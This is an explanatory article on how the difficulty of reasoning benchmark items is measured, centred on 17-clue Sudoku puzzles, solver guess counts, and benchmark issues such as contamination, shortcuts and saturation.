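# Apparent and measured difficulty in reasoning benchmarks

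## What makes a reasoning problem hard, and for whom

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Researchers give the problems to an AI system to measure how well it reasons step by step, and usually report the share it solved. Each problem is called an instance, or item, and a solver is whatever attempts it, whether a search program, a person or a trained model. A reader can conclude little from the score without knowing what the instances demanded. A system that solves 95% of a set of puzzles may have mastered long chains of trial and error, or it may have applied one simple rule many times, and readers can't always tell which by looking at the puzzles.

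Sudoku is the standard example. The solver must complete a partly filled 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains the digits 1 to 9 once each. A grid with 17 given digits, or clues, the fewest that can fix a unique solution, is not necessarily harder than one with 25, though it looks harder because it gives the solver less information. *Nerd Sniped*, by the programmer t-dillon, reports that fast programs solve 17-clue puzzles with only one or two guesses on average. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes a small neural network trained on Sudoku, calls the impression that few clues make a hard puzzle "misleading".

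Items labelled "reasoning" in question benchmarks can demand very different things. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) describe an item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" cannot derive it by thinking. Another item asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are, and the option "populated areas" matches the question by association alone. Nwadike and colleagues reserve the word "reasoning" for a search, a procedure in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what the earlier steps found. On that definition, an instance's difficulty depends on how much searching it takes, which one can count exactly for a computer program.

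### How a search program works

Most puzzle-solving programs combine constraint propagation with guessing. Constraint propagation means drawing forced conclusions from the rules and the known values, without trying anything out. When propagation yields nothing more, the program picks one of several remaining candidates and carries on as if it were right. If a contradiction follows, the program backtracks, undoing the guess and taking another candidate.

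A puzzle with four blank cells, A, B, C and D, is enough to show this. A, B and C form a row; A, B and D form a box. Each of the two groups must contain the digits 1, 2 and 3 once. Clues elsewhere leave these candidates:

| Cell | Candidates |
|---|---|
| A | 1 or 2 |
| B | 1 or 3 |
| C | 1 or 3 |
| D | 2 or 3 |

The search space, the set of all candidate answers before any reasoning, has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 members.

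Suppose a program's only propagation rule is to fill in any cell that has a single candidate left (a "naked single" to Sudoku players) and remove that digit from the other cells in its groups. No cell qualifies at the start, so the program guesses that A is 1. That removes 1 from B and C, so both must be 3, which is a contradiction because they share a row. The program backtracks and sets A to 2, which isn't a guess because no other digit is left. D loses its 2 and becomes 3, B loses its 3 and becomes 1, and C becomes 3. The program solved the puzzle with one guess and one backtrack. If it had happened to try 2 first, it would have made one guess and no backtrack.

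Suppose the program also has a second rule, which places a digit when only one cell in a group can still hold it. Such a digit is called a hidden single. In the row, only A can hold the 2, so the program places it there at once. The other three cells follow as before, and the program makes no guesses.

A cruder program does no propagation. It goes through the cells in alphabetical order and checks each digit only against those already placed. It guesses 1 for A, puts 3 in B, finds no digit left for C and goes back to A. With 2 in A, both 1 and 3 are possible for B, so it guesses 1, which happens to be right. The program has made two guesses by the rule in t-dillon's code, which counts a choice as a guess only if another candidate remains.

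So one small puzzle takes two guesses, one or none, depending on which deductions the program can make. The gap is much larger on full-sized puzzles. t-dillon's plain search takes about 22 million guesses per puzzle on the 17-clue Sudokus that fast programs finish with a guess or two.

The size of the search space is a poor guide to difficulty for the same reason. *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (Norvig, 2006) works through a 17-clue puzzle that singles alone do not solve. After a first round of propagation, 61 cells are still open, and their remaining candidates allow about 4.6 × 10^38 combinations. Norvig estimates that a million computers, each with 1,024 fast processor cores, would have checked almost 1% of these if they had been running since the universe began. His one-page program tried 25 possibilities. One cell, for example, could hold 6 or 9. The program tried 9 and soon reached a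 contradiction, which eliminated half of the combinations.

### Four things that people call difficulty

Apparent difficulty is how hard an instance looks from some visible feature, such as the number of clues, the number of examples, the size of the grid, or the length of the question. It is easy to measure and often has some basis. *Combinatorial Explorations in Su-Doku* (2008) accepts the clue count as an indication of difficulty, but adds that a 17-clue puzzle may still be easy if the first round of propagation goes far enough.

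Solver effort is the work that a named program does on a puzzle, counted in guesses, backtracks, steps or seconds. It is exact and repeatable, but it depends on the program as much as on the puzzle. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (Williams, 2026) therefore writes effort as D with four arguments: the puzzle, the algorithm, the mathematical formulation of the rules, and the task. The task matters because finding a solution is different from proving that no other exists. Two 17-clue puzzles in Williams's collection can both be solved with naked and hidden singles. Under one formulation, proving uniqueness took 0 steps of the underlying optimisation routine for one puzzle and 16,367 for the other. The count was 0 because the software's preliminary simplification stage completed the proof before the counting began. With that stage switched off, the same two proofs took 16,681 and 26,353 steps.

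Human difficulty is the time people need to solve a problem, or the share of them who fail. In Sudoku, neither the number of clues nor the amount of search a computer needs predicts solving time well. *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* (Pelánek, 2014) collected mean solving times for more than 1,700 puzzles from two websites. Solving time had a correlation of 0.25 with the number of clues on one site and 0.27 on the other. For the number of backtracking steps, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.25. Pelánek's explanation is that people dislike systematic search and are bad at it. They look for forced moves instead, so counting a computer's backtracking steps measures work that human players mostly avoid.

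An item's failure rate is the share of a group of AI models that get it wrong. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated item difficulty in six question benchmarks from the recorded answers of more than 4,000 models on each. It used item response theory, a statistical model that estimates item difficulty and solver ability together. Most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and expert rating, barely correlated with these estimates. For mathematics problems, *RIDE* (2025) reports a weak correlation, about 0.34, between difficulty for 35 models and human ratings.

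The difficulty of a puzzle can depend on who is solving it. Van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, wrote Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to different senses of one word, and had three native speakers attempt each. Of the 200 test items, 43 were solved by none of the speakers, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those 43.

### What misjudged difficulty is not

People can misjudge how much a benchmark requires of a system even when the score is sound. The system may have solved each instance by legitimate steps without having seen it before. Three other problems also make benchmark results look better than they are, and they need different remedies.

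Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a simple probe that lets a model answer a test question and then keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test sets word for word, with their answers, though nothing in its input contained them. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Its GSM8K score fell from 91.2 to 17.2 when the leaked items earned no credit. The model might have solved some of those items unaided, so 17.2 is a lower bound, but 91.2 is plainly not a measure of its arithmetic reasoning. According to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), training on reworded duplicates of some items can also raise accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, while mostly not changing accuracy on related benchmarks.

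A natural way to test for contamination is to use new instances. If someone generated a fresh batch of 17-clue Sudokus, a model that had memorised the old ones would do worse, while a model that had learned to apply singles would do as well as before. People who judged the puzzles' difficulty by their clue count would still be wrong.

Shortcuts are harder to separate from misjudged difficulty. A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without the ability the item was supposed to test. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed models only the answer options from multiple-choice tests. GPT-5 still chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions (unrelated to the ARC-AGI grid puzzles). Some of the models' written reasoning relied on superficial cues, such as picking the odd one out. But the models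 also recalled facts, ruled out false options and reconstructed the missing question, all skills that a science test may fairly reward. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports a clearer fault, in which training raised a model's score on a test of visual understanding by 20.4 points with the images and by 18.8 points without them.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts in models' written solutions to hard science and mathematics problems. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct came from guessing, enumeration or similar methods rather than the intended derivation. The true shares may well be higher, because the automatic judge caught only about 61% of the cases that human experts had flagged. The rate rose with benchmark difficulty, from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam,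 a collection of expert-level questions.

One example from Ren and colleagues is a borderline case of a shortcut. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. Six consecutive primes must all lie close to the number's sixth root, here about 200,162, so the problem is easier than the number's length suggests. The model tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 and multiplied neighbouring primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut because the item called for number theory. That classification is open to doubt, since a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves the answer, and there were only 35 odd numbers to test. It is at least as natural to say that the problem was always easy for anyone patient with arithmetic, and that its writers judged its difficulty by the number of digits.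 This dispute hardly arises with Sudoku, because the rules of the puzzle prescribe no method.

Saturation, finally, concerns the comparison between models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its best models score near the observed ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. They divide the gap between the best and the fifth-best score by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, call the result R, and compute an index exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above. The exact count depends on how much uncertainty one assumes for a test set of a given size, and other assumptions moved most benchmarks into a different band of the index, though their ranking stayed much the same. A saturated benchmark may have been trivial from the start,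 or it may have been hard and several models are now good enough to master it. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can be a sign of real progress. The index cannot distinguish these cases because it does not measure what the items required.

### Hard problem types and easy instances

In complexity theory, Sudoku is NP-complete, which might seem to prove that Sudoku puzzles are hard. A problem type is NP-complete if there is a fast way to check a proposed answer, and if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every other type whose answers can be checked fast. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is easy, but *Solving Sudoku by Heuristic Search* notes that all known methods of solving the general puzzle are inefficient.

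The theorem is about the general puzzle, played on an N×N grid, and describes the hardest puzzles that occur as N grows. Any number of other puzzles can still be easy. Anybody can complete a grid of a million cells with one blank, for example. The theorem also doesn't apply to the ordinary newspaper puzzle, because its size is fixed. Williams similarly notes that a related result, on finding a second solution when one is given, does not directly describe the effort on 9×9 puzzles. In practice that effort is small. Pelánek calls it a simple programming exercise to write a solver that combines backtracking with propagation and solves 1,000 Sudokus in under a second.

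A long running time on one grid does not prove that the grid itself is hard. Norvig generated a million random grids, and the slowest took the program 189 seconds, against an average of 0.01. That grid had more than one solution, so it was not a proper Sudoku. Norvig then changed the program to try candidate digits in random order and ran it on the same grid 30 times. It took under 0.02 seconds in 27 of the runs and about 190 seconds in the other three.

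## Sudoku puzzles with 17 clues

Gordon Royle, a mathematician at the University of Western Australia, started collecting 17-clue Sudokus in early 2005 to find out how few clues can fix a unique solution, and in particular whether 16 could be enough. Royle wasn't looking for hard puzzles. Royle's February 2012 article for The Conversation describes finding a handful of 17-clue puzzles on a Japanese-language website, altering them slightly to make more, and adding puzzles that other people sent in. By 2009 the list held 49,151 puzzles. No two can be turned into each other by changes such as renaming the digits or rotating the grid.

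Royle's list seems to contain nearly all 17-clue puzzles. McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2012), in *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, mention a correspondent who sent Royle 700 puzzles, of which only 33 were new. They also searched a random sample of completed grids, one in every 5,000, and found 17-clue puzzles in nine of them, compared with the 9.26 expected if Royle's list is complete. Lin, Wu and Wei (2013) proved that exactly 95 of the 17-clue puzzles have just three clues in their top three rows, and Royle already had all 95. Measurements on the list therefore describe nearly all 17-clue puzzles, and nobody selected them for being hard or easy.

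### The proof that 16 clues are too few

Seven clues are easy to rule out. At least two digits would be missing from them, and swapping those two digits throughout a solution gives a second solution. McGuire and colleagues knew of no pen-and-paper proof that rules out even eight clues, so they settled the question by computer.

Their method relies on unavoidable sets. An unavoidable set is a group of cells in a completed grid whose digits one can rearrange to get another valid grid. Suppose row 1 has a 5 in column 1 and an 8 in column 4, while row 2 has an 8 in column 1 and a 5 in column 4. Swapping the 5s and 8s in these four cells leaves every row, column and box with the same digits as before. A puzzle with no clue in any of these four cells therefore has at least two solutions. To have only one solution, a puzzle must have at least one clue in every unavoidable set in the grid.

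There are 5,472,730,538 essentially different completed grids. For each one, the program collected up to 384 unavoidable sets, listed every choice of 16 cells that included at least one cell from each set, and ran those choices through a Sudoku solver. Every choice had more than one solution. The search took about 7.1 million core hours during 2011. As a check, McGuire and colleagues ran a version that searched for 17-clue puzzles on all the grids known to contain them, and it found every known puzzle.

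Most grids don't have a 17-clue puzzle. The solutions to Royle's puzzles are 46,294 different grids, about one in 118,000. *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues* (2026) constructs 9×9 grids for which 17 clues are too few.

The theorem establishes how much information a puzzle must contain, but it does not measure how hard the puzzle is to solve. McGuire and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of rating difficulty. The press sometimes confused the two. TheJournal.ie's *Can't get harder than this* reported that McGuire had discovered "a limit to how hard a Sudoku puzzle can get". Royle's article, published a few weeks later, warns that a puzzle with few clues is not necessarily difficult.

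### Few clues as a sign of difficulty in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers made the same assumption as the newspaper. Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) trained a neural network on Sudoku and reported in *Recurrent Relational Networks* that it solved 96.6% of "the hardest Sudoku puzzles", meaning those with 17 clues. They call puzzles with 33 clues "simple" and, in a footnote, invite readers to try a 17-clue puzzle "to appreciate the difficulty".

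The network treats each of the 81 cells as a node that exchanges messages with the other cells in its row, column and box. It repeats the exchange many times and then outputs a digit for every cell. It fully solved 94.1% of the 17-clue puzzles after 32 rounds and 96.6% after 64. Puzzles with 33 clues took only about 10 rounds, so for this network the number of clues did predict how many rounds it needed.

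The way Palm and colleagues built their dataset explains why. They split Royle's 49,151 puzzles into pools of 38,151 for training, 1,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. They then drew puzzles from each pool, added between 0 and 17 digits taken at random from the solution, and randomly renamed the digits. This gave 216,000 puzzles, spread evenly over clue counts from 17 to 34.

A 33-clue puzzle in this dataset is a 17-clue puzzle with 16 of the answers filled in, so it must be at least as easy as the original for anyone who uses the extra digits properly. The dataset can support the claim that giving away answers makes a puzzle easier, but not that 17-clue puzzles are harder than 25-clue puzzles from other sources, because it contains none of those.

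Palm and colleagues nevertheless compare the difficulty of different collections by clue count. They list an earlier network that solved 70% of a set with 24 to 36 clues per puzzle, and describe that set as easier. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) likewise calls Palm's dataset "much harder" than one with 31 to 42 clues, citing the difference in clue ranges. Both statements may well be true, since puzzles with more than 30 clues usually contain many redundant ones, but someone would have to run a solver on the puzzles to find out.

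### How much guessing the puzzles take

t-dillon reports guess counts for the 17-clue puzzles on Royle's list. The plain search, with its 22 million guesses, took about half a second per puzzle. Three fast programs averaged 1.00, 1.30 and 1.84 guesses and took about three millionths of a second per puzzle. They solved between 70% and 74% of the puzzles without guessing.

Much simpler deductions, naked and hidden singles, are enough to solve 45% of the puzzles completely. Only 0.07% of the list, or about 34 puzzles, have no single at the start.

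t-dillon's project page describes the 17-clue puzzles as "generally very easy" and has a later table that covers more programs. Three of them, including Norvig's, solve 44.6% of the list without guessing, which matches the share that singles can solve. Norvig's program averages 4.84 guesses per puzzle. t-dillon's own best program averages 0.61 and solves 78.7% of the puzzles without guessing, so it averages about three guesses on the rest.

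Helmut Simonis, then at Imperial College London, had obtained similar results much earlier. Simonis (2005), in *Sudoku as a Constraint Problem*, took 7,611 puzzles from an early version of Royle's list and counted how many a program could solve by propagation alone:

| Deductions allowed | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| Fill a cell that has one candidate left | 0% |
| Also place a digit that has one possible cell left in a row, column or box | 48.7% |
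| Draw every conclusion that follows from any one row, column or box | 70.3% |
| Also compare each row or column with the boxes it crosses | 85.5% |

The remaining puzzles needed only limited trial and error. Simonis let the program temporarily put a digit in a cell and rule it out if propagation led directly to a contradiction. With this one-step test and the third set of deductions in the table, the program solved all 7,611 puzzles.

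Andrew Stuart, who runs the website SudokuWiki, judges difficulty by the deductions that human players use. In *A New Metric for Difficult Sudoku Puzzles*, he starts with about 46,000 puzzles that have 17 clues, the minimum, and discards every one that can be solved with basic strategies such as singles, pairs and triples. That leaves 7,494, so about 84% were easy by this standard. Sixteen of the remaining puzzles cannot be solved with basic strategies even after one correct digit is added, whichever digit it is. Stuart grades ten of those 16 as "extreme", the highest grade he mentions.

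If the 17-clue puzzles in Palm's test were typical of Royle's list, singles would have solved about 45% of them. To reach 96.6% overall, the network must have solved at least about 94% of the rest. By the same arithmetic, it solved at least 84% of the puzzles on which t-dillon's best program has to guess. So the network learned much more than singles, which is an achievement for a system that nobody had programmed with solving techniques. But its score is poor evidence that it can search through long sequences of guesses, because none of the puzzles that Simonis tested requires such a search.

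### A deduction on a 17-clue puzzle

The difference between 0% and 48.7% in Simonis's table comes from one rule, that each digit must have a place in every row, column and box. A puzzle that t-dillon prints shows how the rule works.

| | Col 1 | Col 2 | Col 3 | Col 4 | Col 5 | Col 6 | Col 7 | Col 8 | Col 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 5 | | | | | | 3 | 7 | |
| **Row 2** | | | | 6 | | | | | |
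| **Row 3** | | | | | | | | | |
| **Row 4** | 7 | | | 5 | 4 | | | | |
| **Row 5** | | 4 | | | | | | | 2 |
| **Row 6** | | | | 1 | | | 6 | | |
| **Row 7** | | 6 | | | 8 | 3 | | | |
| **Row 8** | | | | | | 2 | | 4 | |
| **Row 9** | | | 1 | | | | | | |

It certainly looks hard. Row 3 is empty, and there is no 9 anywhere among the clues.

The middle-right box (rows 4 to 6, columns 7 to 9) is missing a 4. Row 4 already has a 4 in column 5, and row 5 has one in column 2, so the box's 4 must go in row 6. In that row, column 7 holds a 6, and column 8 already has a 4 in row 8, so the 4 goes in column 9.

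A program that only checks which digits each cell can hold would miss this. For row 6, column 9, the clues exclude only 1, 2 and 6, which leaves six candidates. No cell in the starting grid has only one candidate. The closest is row 8, column 4, which could be 7 or 9. The program therefore has to guess immediately, while a person can fill in a digit after a few seconds.

The new 4 leads to further moves. The same box needs a 7, and the 7s in row 4 and column 8 had left two cells for it: row 5, column 7, and row 6, column 9. The second now holds the 4, so the 7 goes in row 5, column 7.

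In the centre box, the 2s in row 5 and column 6 force a 2 into row 6, column 5. The box's 7 can't go in row 4 or, after the last move, in row 5. The box's only open cell in row 6 is in column 6, so the 7 goes there. In the bottom-middle box, the 1s in column 4 and row 9 force a 1 into row 8, column 5.

By this point, the cell in row 1, column 5 is a naked single. Column 5 contains 1, 2, 4 and 8, row 1 contains 3, 5 and 7, and the top-middle box contains a 6, so the cell must be 9.

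### Why the extra rule makes such a difference

The rule about places is logically redundant in Sudoku. A row has nine cells, each cell holds one of nine digits, and no digit occurs twice, so every digit must occur once. A person can see this by counting, but a program that works by propagation may be unable to derive it.

To show why, t-dillon writes the rules of Sudoku as a list of logical statements. A minimal list has 8,829 statements, of which 81 require each cell to hold some digit and 8,748 forbid the same digit in two cells of one row, column or box. Propagation removes the possibilities that the known digits contradict, and the program acts when a statement has only one possibility left. In the printed puzzle, the statement about row 6, column 9 still has six possibilities, so the program does not act on it.

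The remedy is to add 243 statements, one for each digit in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. One is that the middle-right box has a 4 in one of its nine cells. The clues rule out eight of those cells, so the program places the 4 in the ninth.

The program could in principle have derived the additional statements from the original ones, but t-dillon points out that this would take very many steps. The additional statements are instances of the pigeonhole principle, which says that ten pigeons can't occupy nine holes without sharing. Logicians' standard method for deriving new statements by combining pairs of old ones is called resolution, and resolution proofs of this principle grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. That theorem doesn't give the length of the proof for nine digits. Simonis's table is better evidence for actual Sudokus, since it shows the effect of adding the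 rule while the rest of the program stays the same.

The rule about places accounts for only part of the gap between 22 million guesses and one. The plain search also guesses so often because it fills the cells row by row from the top, however little is known about them. In the printed puzzle, the top three rows contain only four clues, so the program fills 23 cells with little to constrain them before it reaches the clues in row 4. It detects most mistakes in those rows much later, after a great deal of wasted work. On another collection, t-dillon cut the same program's guesses about 2,000-fold just by making it choose the cell with the fewest candidates first.

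The 17-clue puzzles were the hardest for the plain search, which made more guesses on them than on any other collection that t-dillon tried, including lists of the hardest known Sudokus.

### Why 17 clues might make deduction easy

t-dillon suggests a reason why better programs find these puzzles so easy. Seventeen clues are the bare minimum, so they must have "a high degree of orthogonality", which usually leads to many trivial consequences. In other words, the clues can't afford to repeat one another. Each must exclude possibilities that the rest leave open, and together they exclude so much that forced moves appear almost everywhere.

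McGuire and colleagues proved that no 16-clue puzzle has a unique solution, so a 17-clue puzzle can't contain a redundant clue. But every minimal puzzle needs all its clues by definition, so lack of redundancy can't be what sets the 17-clue puzzles apart. The explanation has to be that their clues overlap less than those of other minimal puzzles, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem.

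The claim that little overlap makes deductions easy is also only an argument. If 17 clues fix the solution, the other 64 digits follow from them, but not necessarily in a few steps. A puzzle with a unique solution could still require much trial and error, and the harder puzzles in Royle's list come closer to this.

t-dillon found that singles are available at the start in 99.93% of the puzzles and are enough to solve 45% of them, but did not measure the overlap between clues. One could measure it by counting, for each clue, the candidates that no other clue removes. If the explanation is right, puzzles with less overlap should have more singles, both within Royle's list and among minimal puzzles with more clues.

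### Clue counts and difficulty in minimal puzzles

A fair test of whether few clues make a puzzle hard has to exclude redundant clues. Newspaper puzzles have many of these, and Simonis found that one can often remove more than ten clues from a published puzzle without losing the unique solution. Redundant clues make a puzzle easier, so a mixed collection will tend to show a link between clue count and difficulty that reflects only how many redundant clues each puzzle has.

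Berthier (2009), in *Unbiased Statistics of a Constraint Satisfaction Problem*, therefore looked only at minimal puzzles. Berthier generated a million of them and rated each in two ways. The first rating is the length of the longest chain of linked candidates a solver must consider to eliminate a digit. It is 0 if the solver needs only direct elimination and filling in cells or digits with one remaining possibility. The second, SER, is an older scale that fits players' sense of difficulty. The two ratings correlate closely (0.895).

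The correlation between the number of clues and difficulty was only 0.12 on either scale, which accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in difficulty. Unexpectedly, the puzzles with more clues were slightly harder.

The exact figure may be unreliable for two reasons. Over 90% of the puzzles had between 23 and 26 clues, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. The generator also did not produce a fair sample of minimal puzzles. It started from a completed grid and removed digits one at a time until no more could be removed. If removing a digit allowed a second solution, the program put it back and tried a different one. Because it kept trying to remove one more clue, it overproduced puzzles with few clues. Generators that start from an empty grid and add clues are even more biased toward such puzzles.

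Berthier could not calculate the size of this bias, so he changed the procedure. The new generator discards the whole grid as soon as a removal allows a second solution, and starts again with another. It is very slow, using about 250,000 grids for each puzzle it produces. It is still biased towards puzzles with few clues, but by a known amount. For each n, a random sequence of removals passes through exactly one of the C(81, n) ways to choose n remaining cells from 81, so it reaches any particular n-clue puzzle with probability 1/C(81, n). Since C(81, 30) is about 61 times as large as C(81, 24), a given 24-clue puzzle turns up about 61 times as often as a given 30-clue puzzle. Weighting the results to correct for this bias gives an estimate for all minimal puzzles.

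| Source of the minimal puzzles | Mean number of clues | Rated 0 for chain length | Mean SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding clues to an empty grid | 23.9 | 46% | 3.50 |
| Removing clues, with digits put back | 24.4 | 42% | 3.77 |
| Removing clues, with failed grids discarded | 25.7 | 35% | 4.29 |
| All minimal puzzles, estimated | 26.6 | 29% | 4.73 |

The standard generators produce puzzles that are easier than the average minimal puzzle and have fewer clues. The last two rows come from the same sample before and after weighting. The weighting raises the mean number of clues by 0.9 and the mean difficulty by 0.44, so each additional clue is associated with an increase of about half a point on the SER scale. This suggests a somewhat stronger link than the correlation of 0.12 does, but difficulty varies much more between individual puzzles, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Sudoku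 benchmarks generated in the usual way are therefore likely to be easier than a fair sample, despite their low clue counts.

All the generated puzzles in Berthier's study had between 19 and 31 clues, so the results don't cover Royle's list directly, but they are consistent with it. A chain rating of 0 corresponds roughly to a puzzle that singles can solve, which is the case for an estimated 29% of all minimal puzzles and for 45% of those with 17 clues. This gives some support to t-dillon's explanation, though other differences between the collections could also account for the gap.

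Simonis also tested 34 Sudokus that the *Daily Telegraph* had graded "tough" or "diabolical", which had 28 clues on average. Singles solved none of them. The strongest propagation solved eight (24%), compared with about 85% of the 17-clue puzzles.

### The peak at 26 or 27 clues

In *Problem Solving at the Edge of Chaos*, Prates and Lamb (2018) filled a blank grid at random, erased a random set of cells and counted how often a program had to backtrack to complete it. They did this 100,000 times for each number of clues, with two programs. The average number of backtracks peaked at 26 clues for Gecode, a general constraint solver, and at 27 for QQwing, which uses Sudoku-specific strategies.

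Their explanation is that a program soon finds a solution when a grid has very few clues, because many solutions exist, and quickly detects wrong guesses when a grid has many clues. It backtracks most in between, where solutions are scarce but wrong guesses still take a long time to detect.

We can't infer anything about Royle's puzzles from the low end of this curve. Prates and Lamb describe no check that their grids have a unique solution, and at 17 clues practically none can have one. The chance that 17 randomly chosen clues determine the solution is roughly one in 10^22, which is the size of Royle's list divided by the number of grids and by the number of ways to choose 17 cells. Prates and Lamb's 17-clue grids are easy because they have so many solutions, whereas Royle's are easy despite having only one. Programs almost always have to guess on random grids with few clues, while the better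 programs in t-dillon's tests solve most of Royle's puzzles without guessing.

Grids with several solutions probably don't fully explain the peak. Prates and Lamb also tested published puzzles from the website fed-sudoku.eu, and backtracking peaked at 27 clues there too, although these puzzles were much easier than the random ones. Publishers normally make sure that a puzzle has one solution, but they also add redundant clues and print far more puzzles at some clue counts than at others, so the exact position of that second peak depends partly on their habits.

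## Sudoku datasets compared by average number of guesses

Machine-learning researchers mostly used a Sudoku dataset from the website Kaggle, but elementary techniques can solve all of it. Wang and colleagues wanted harder puzzles for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the neural network in their 2025 paper, so they assembled a new dataset, Sudoku-Extreme. They called the apparent difficulty of 17-clue puzzles misleading and judged their dataset's difficulty by how much a good program has to guess.

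The easy part has 1,149,158 puzzles, taken from Kaggle, Royle's 17-clue list and an unbiased sample of Sudokus. The hard part has 3,104,157, taken from lists of puzzles that Sudoku enthusiasts regard as exceptionally difficult for people. Wang and colleagues kept about a tenth of the total for testing and made sure that no test puzzle was a transformed copy of a training puzzle, for instance one with its digits renamed. The main experiments trained HRM on only 1,000 puzzles.

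The published puzzle counts don't quite match. The full training set has 3,831,994 puzzles, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), which uses the same data, reports 422,786 in the test set. Together, the two sets have 1,465 more puzzles than the easy and hard parts combined. Magic Tour, one of the hard lists, has exactly 1,465 puzzles, so Wang and colleagues probably left it out of their count. The difference is too small to noticeably affect any average.

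They graded the puzzles with tdoku, t-dillon's fast program. It averaged 22 backtracks per puzzle on Sudoku-Extreme and 0.45 on Sudoku-Bench, a benchmark of hand-made puzzles also from 2025. Most puzzles in the main part of Sudoku-Bench have extra rules, and tdoku handles only the ordinary ones, so the 0.45 average can only apply to the ordinary Sudokus that come with the benchmark.

### Guess counts for six collections

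t-dillon ran several programs on most of the collections that later went into Sudoku-Extreme. The table shows the results for the plain search and for sk_bforce2, which made the fewest guesses of the three fast programs. The forum lists come from the Enjoy Sudoku players' forum, whose members search for hard puzzles and rate them. The rating in the fifth row is the SER scale, on which Berthier's average minimal puzzle scores about 4.7.

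| Collection | Guesses per puzzle, plain search | Guesses per puzzle, sk_bforce2 | Solved by sk_bforce2 without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 54 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 17-clue | 22,231,849 | 1.00 | 73.8% |
| Magic Tour (1,465 puzzles) | 1,371,525 | 15.44 | 3.6% |
| Forum list (over 2 million) | 191,717 | 103.45 | 0.0% |
| Forum list, rated above 11.0 (about 49,000) | 241,328 | 122.66 | 0.0% |
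| Forum's original list (376) | 736,916 | 271.74 | 0.0% |

The 17-clue puzzles are by far the hardest collection for the plain search and the second easiest for sk_bforce2. The Kaggle puzzles are the easiest for both programs, as expected, since they have 35 clues on average and t-dillon describes them as "almost solved". Across the other five collections, the two programs' difficulty rankings are negatively correlated (rank correlation −0.6). The two other fast programs rank all six collections in the same order as sk_bforce2, although one makes about a third more guesses on the forum's original list.

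The plain search makes nearly six times as many guesses on Magic Tour as on the forum puzzles rated above 11. With t-dillon's improvement, which fills the cell with the fewest candidates first, the averages fall to 647 guesses on Magic Tour and 872 on the forum puzzles. Magic Tour is then the easier dataset, as it is for the fast programs.

The order of the datasets depends on the program, but tdoku is a reasonable choice for grading them because several good programs, written by different people, give similar rankings. This is partly because they all make similar deductions, so a solver that works quite differently might rank the datasets differently.

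### What an average of 22 can hide

The easy part is 27% of Sudoku-Extreme (1,149,158 out of 4,253,315 puzzles). If these puzzles need almost no guessing, the remaining 73% must average 22 / 0.73, or about 30 backtracks. Even if the easy puzzles needed five backtracks each, the hard ones would still average (22 − 0.27 × 5) / 0.73, or about 28.

Even 30 may be far from the number of guesses a typical hard puzzle takes. Guess counts tend to have a long tail, because a wrong guess can lead to a contradiction at once or only after hundreds of further guesses. A few very hard puzzles can therefore determine the average. Suppose five puzzles take 0, 1, 3, 7 and 99 guesses. Their mean is 22, though four of the five take no more than 7. The next table shows what happens to four summaries if the last puzzle takes 999 guesses instead.

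| Summary | 0, 1, 3, 7, 99 | 0, 1, 3, 7, 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22 | 202 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Logarithmic average | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Share solved without guessing | 20% | 20% |

The mean grows ninefold because of one puzzle, while the median, the middle value, does not change. The logarithmic average lies in between. To calculate it, one adds 1 to every count (because zero has no logarithm), averages the logarithms, converts the result back and subtracts 1. For the first set this gives (1 × 2 × 4 × 8 × 100)^(1/5) − 1, or about 4.8. The logarithmic average treats a step from 10 guesses to 100 as equal to a step from 100 to 1,000, which makes sense if one cares about how many times harder a puzzle is.

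The 17-clue list has a mean of 1.00 guesses per puzzle, which shows little of how the guesses are distributed. sk_bforce2 solves about three quarters of the puzzles without guessing, so the median is 0, and the remaining quarter take an average of 3.8 guesses.

The median and the share of puzzles solved without guessing can also hide differences between datasets. The median is 0 for both the Kaggle and the 17-clue puzzles. The share solved without guessing is 0.0% for all three forum lists, although their mean number of guesses ranges from 103 to 272. It would be best to publish the whole distribution, or at least two or three of these figures, for each source collection.

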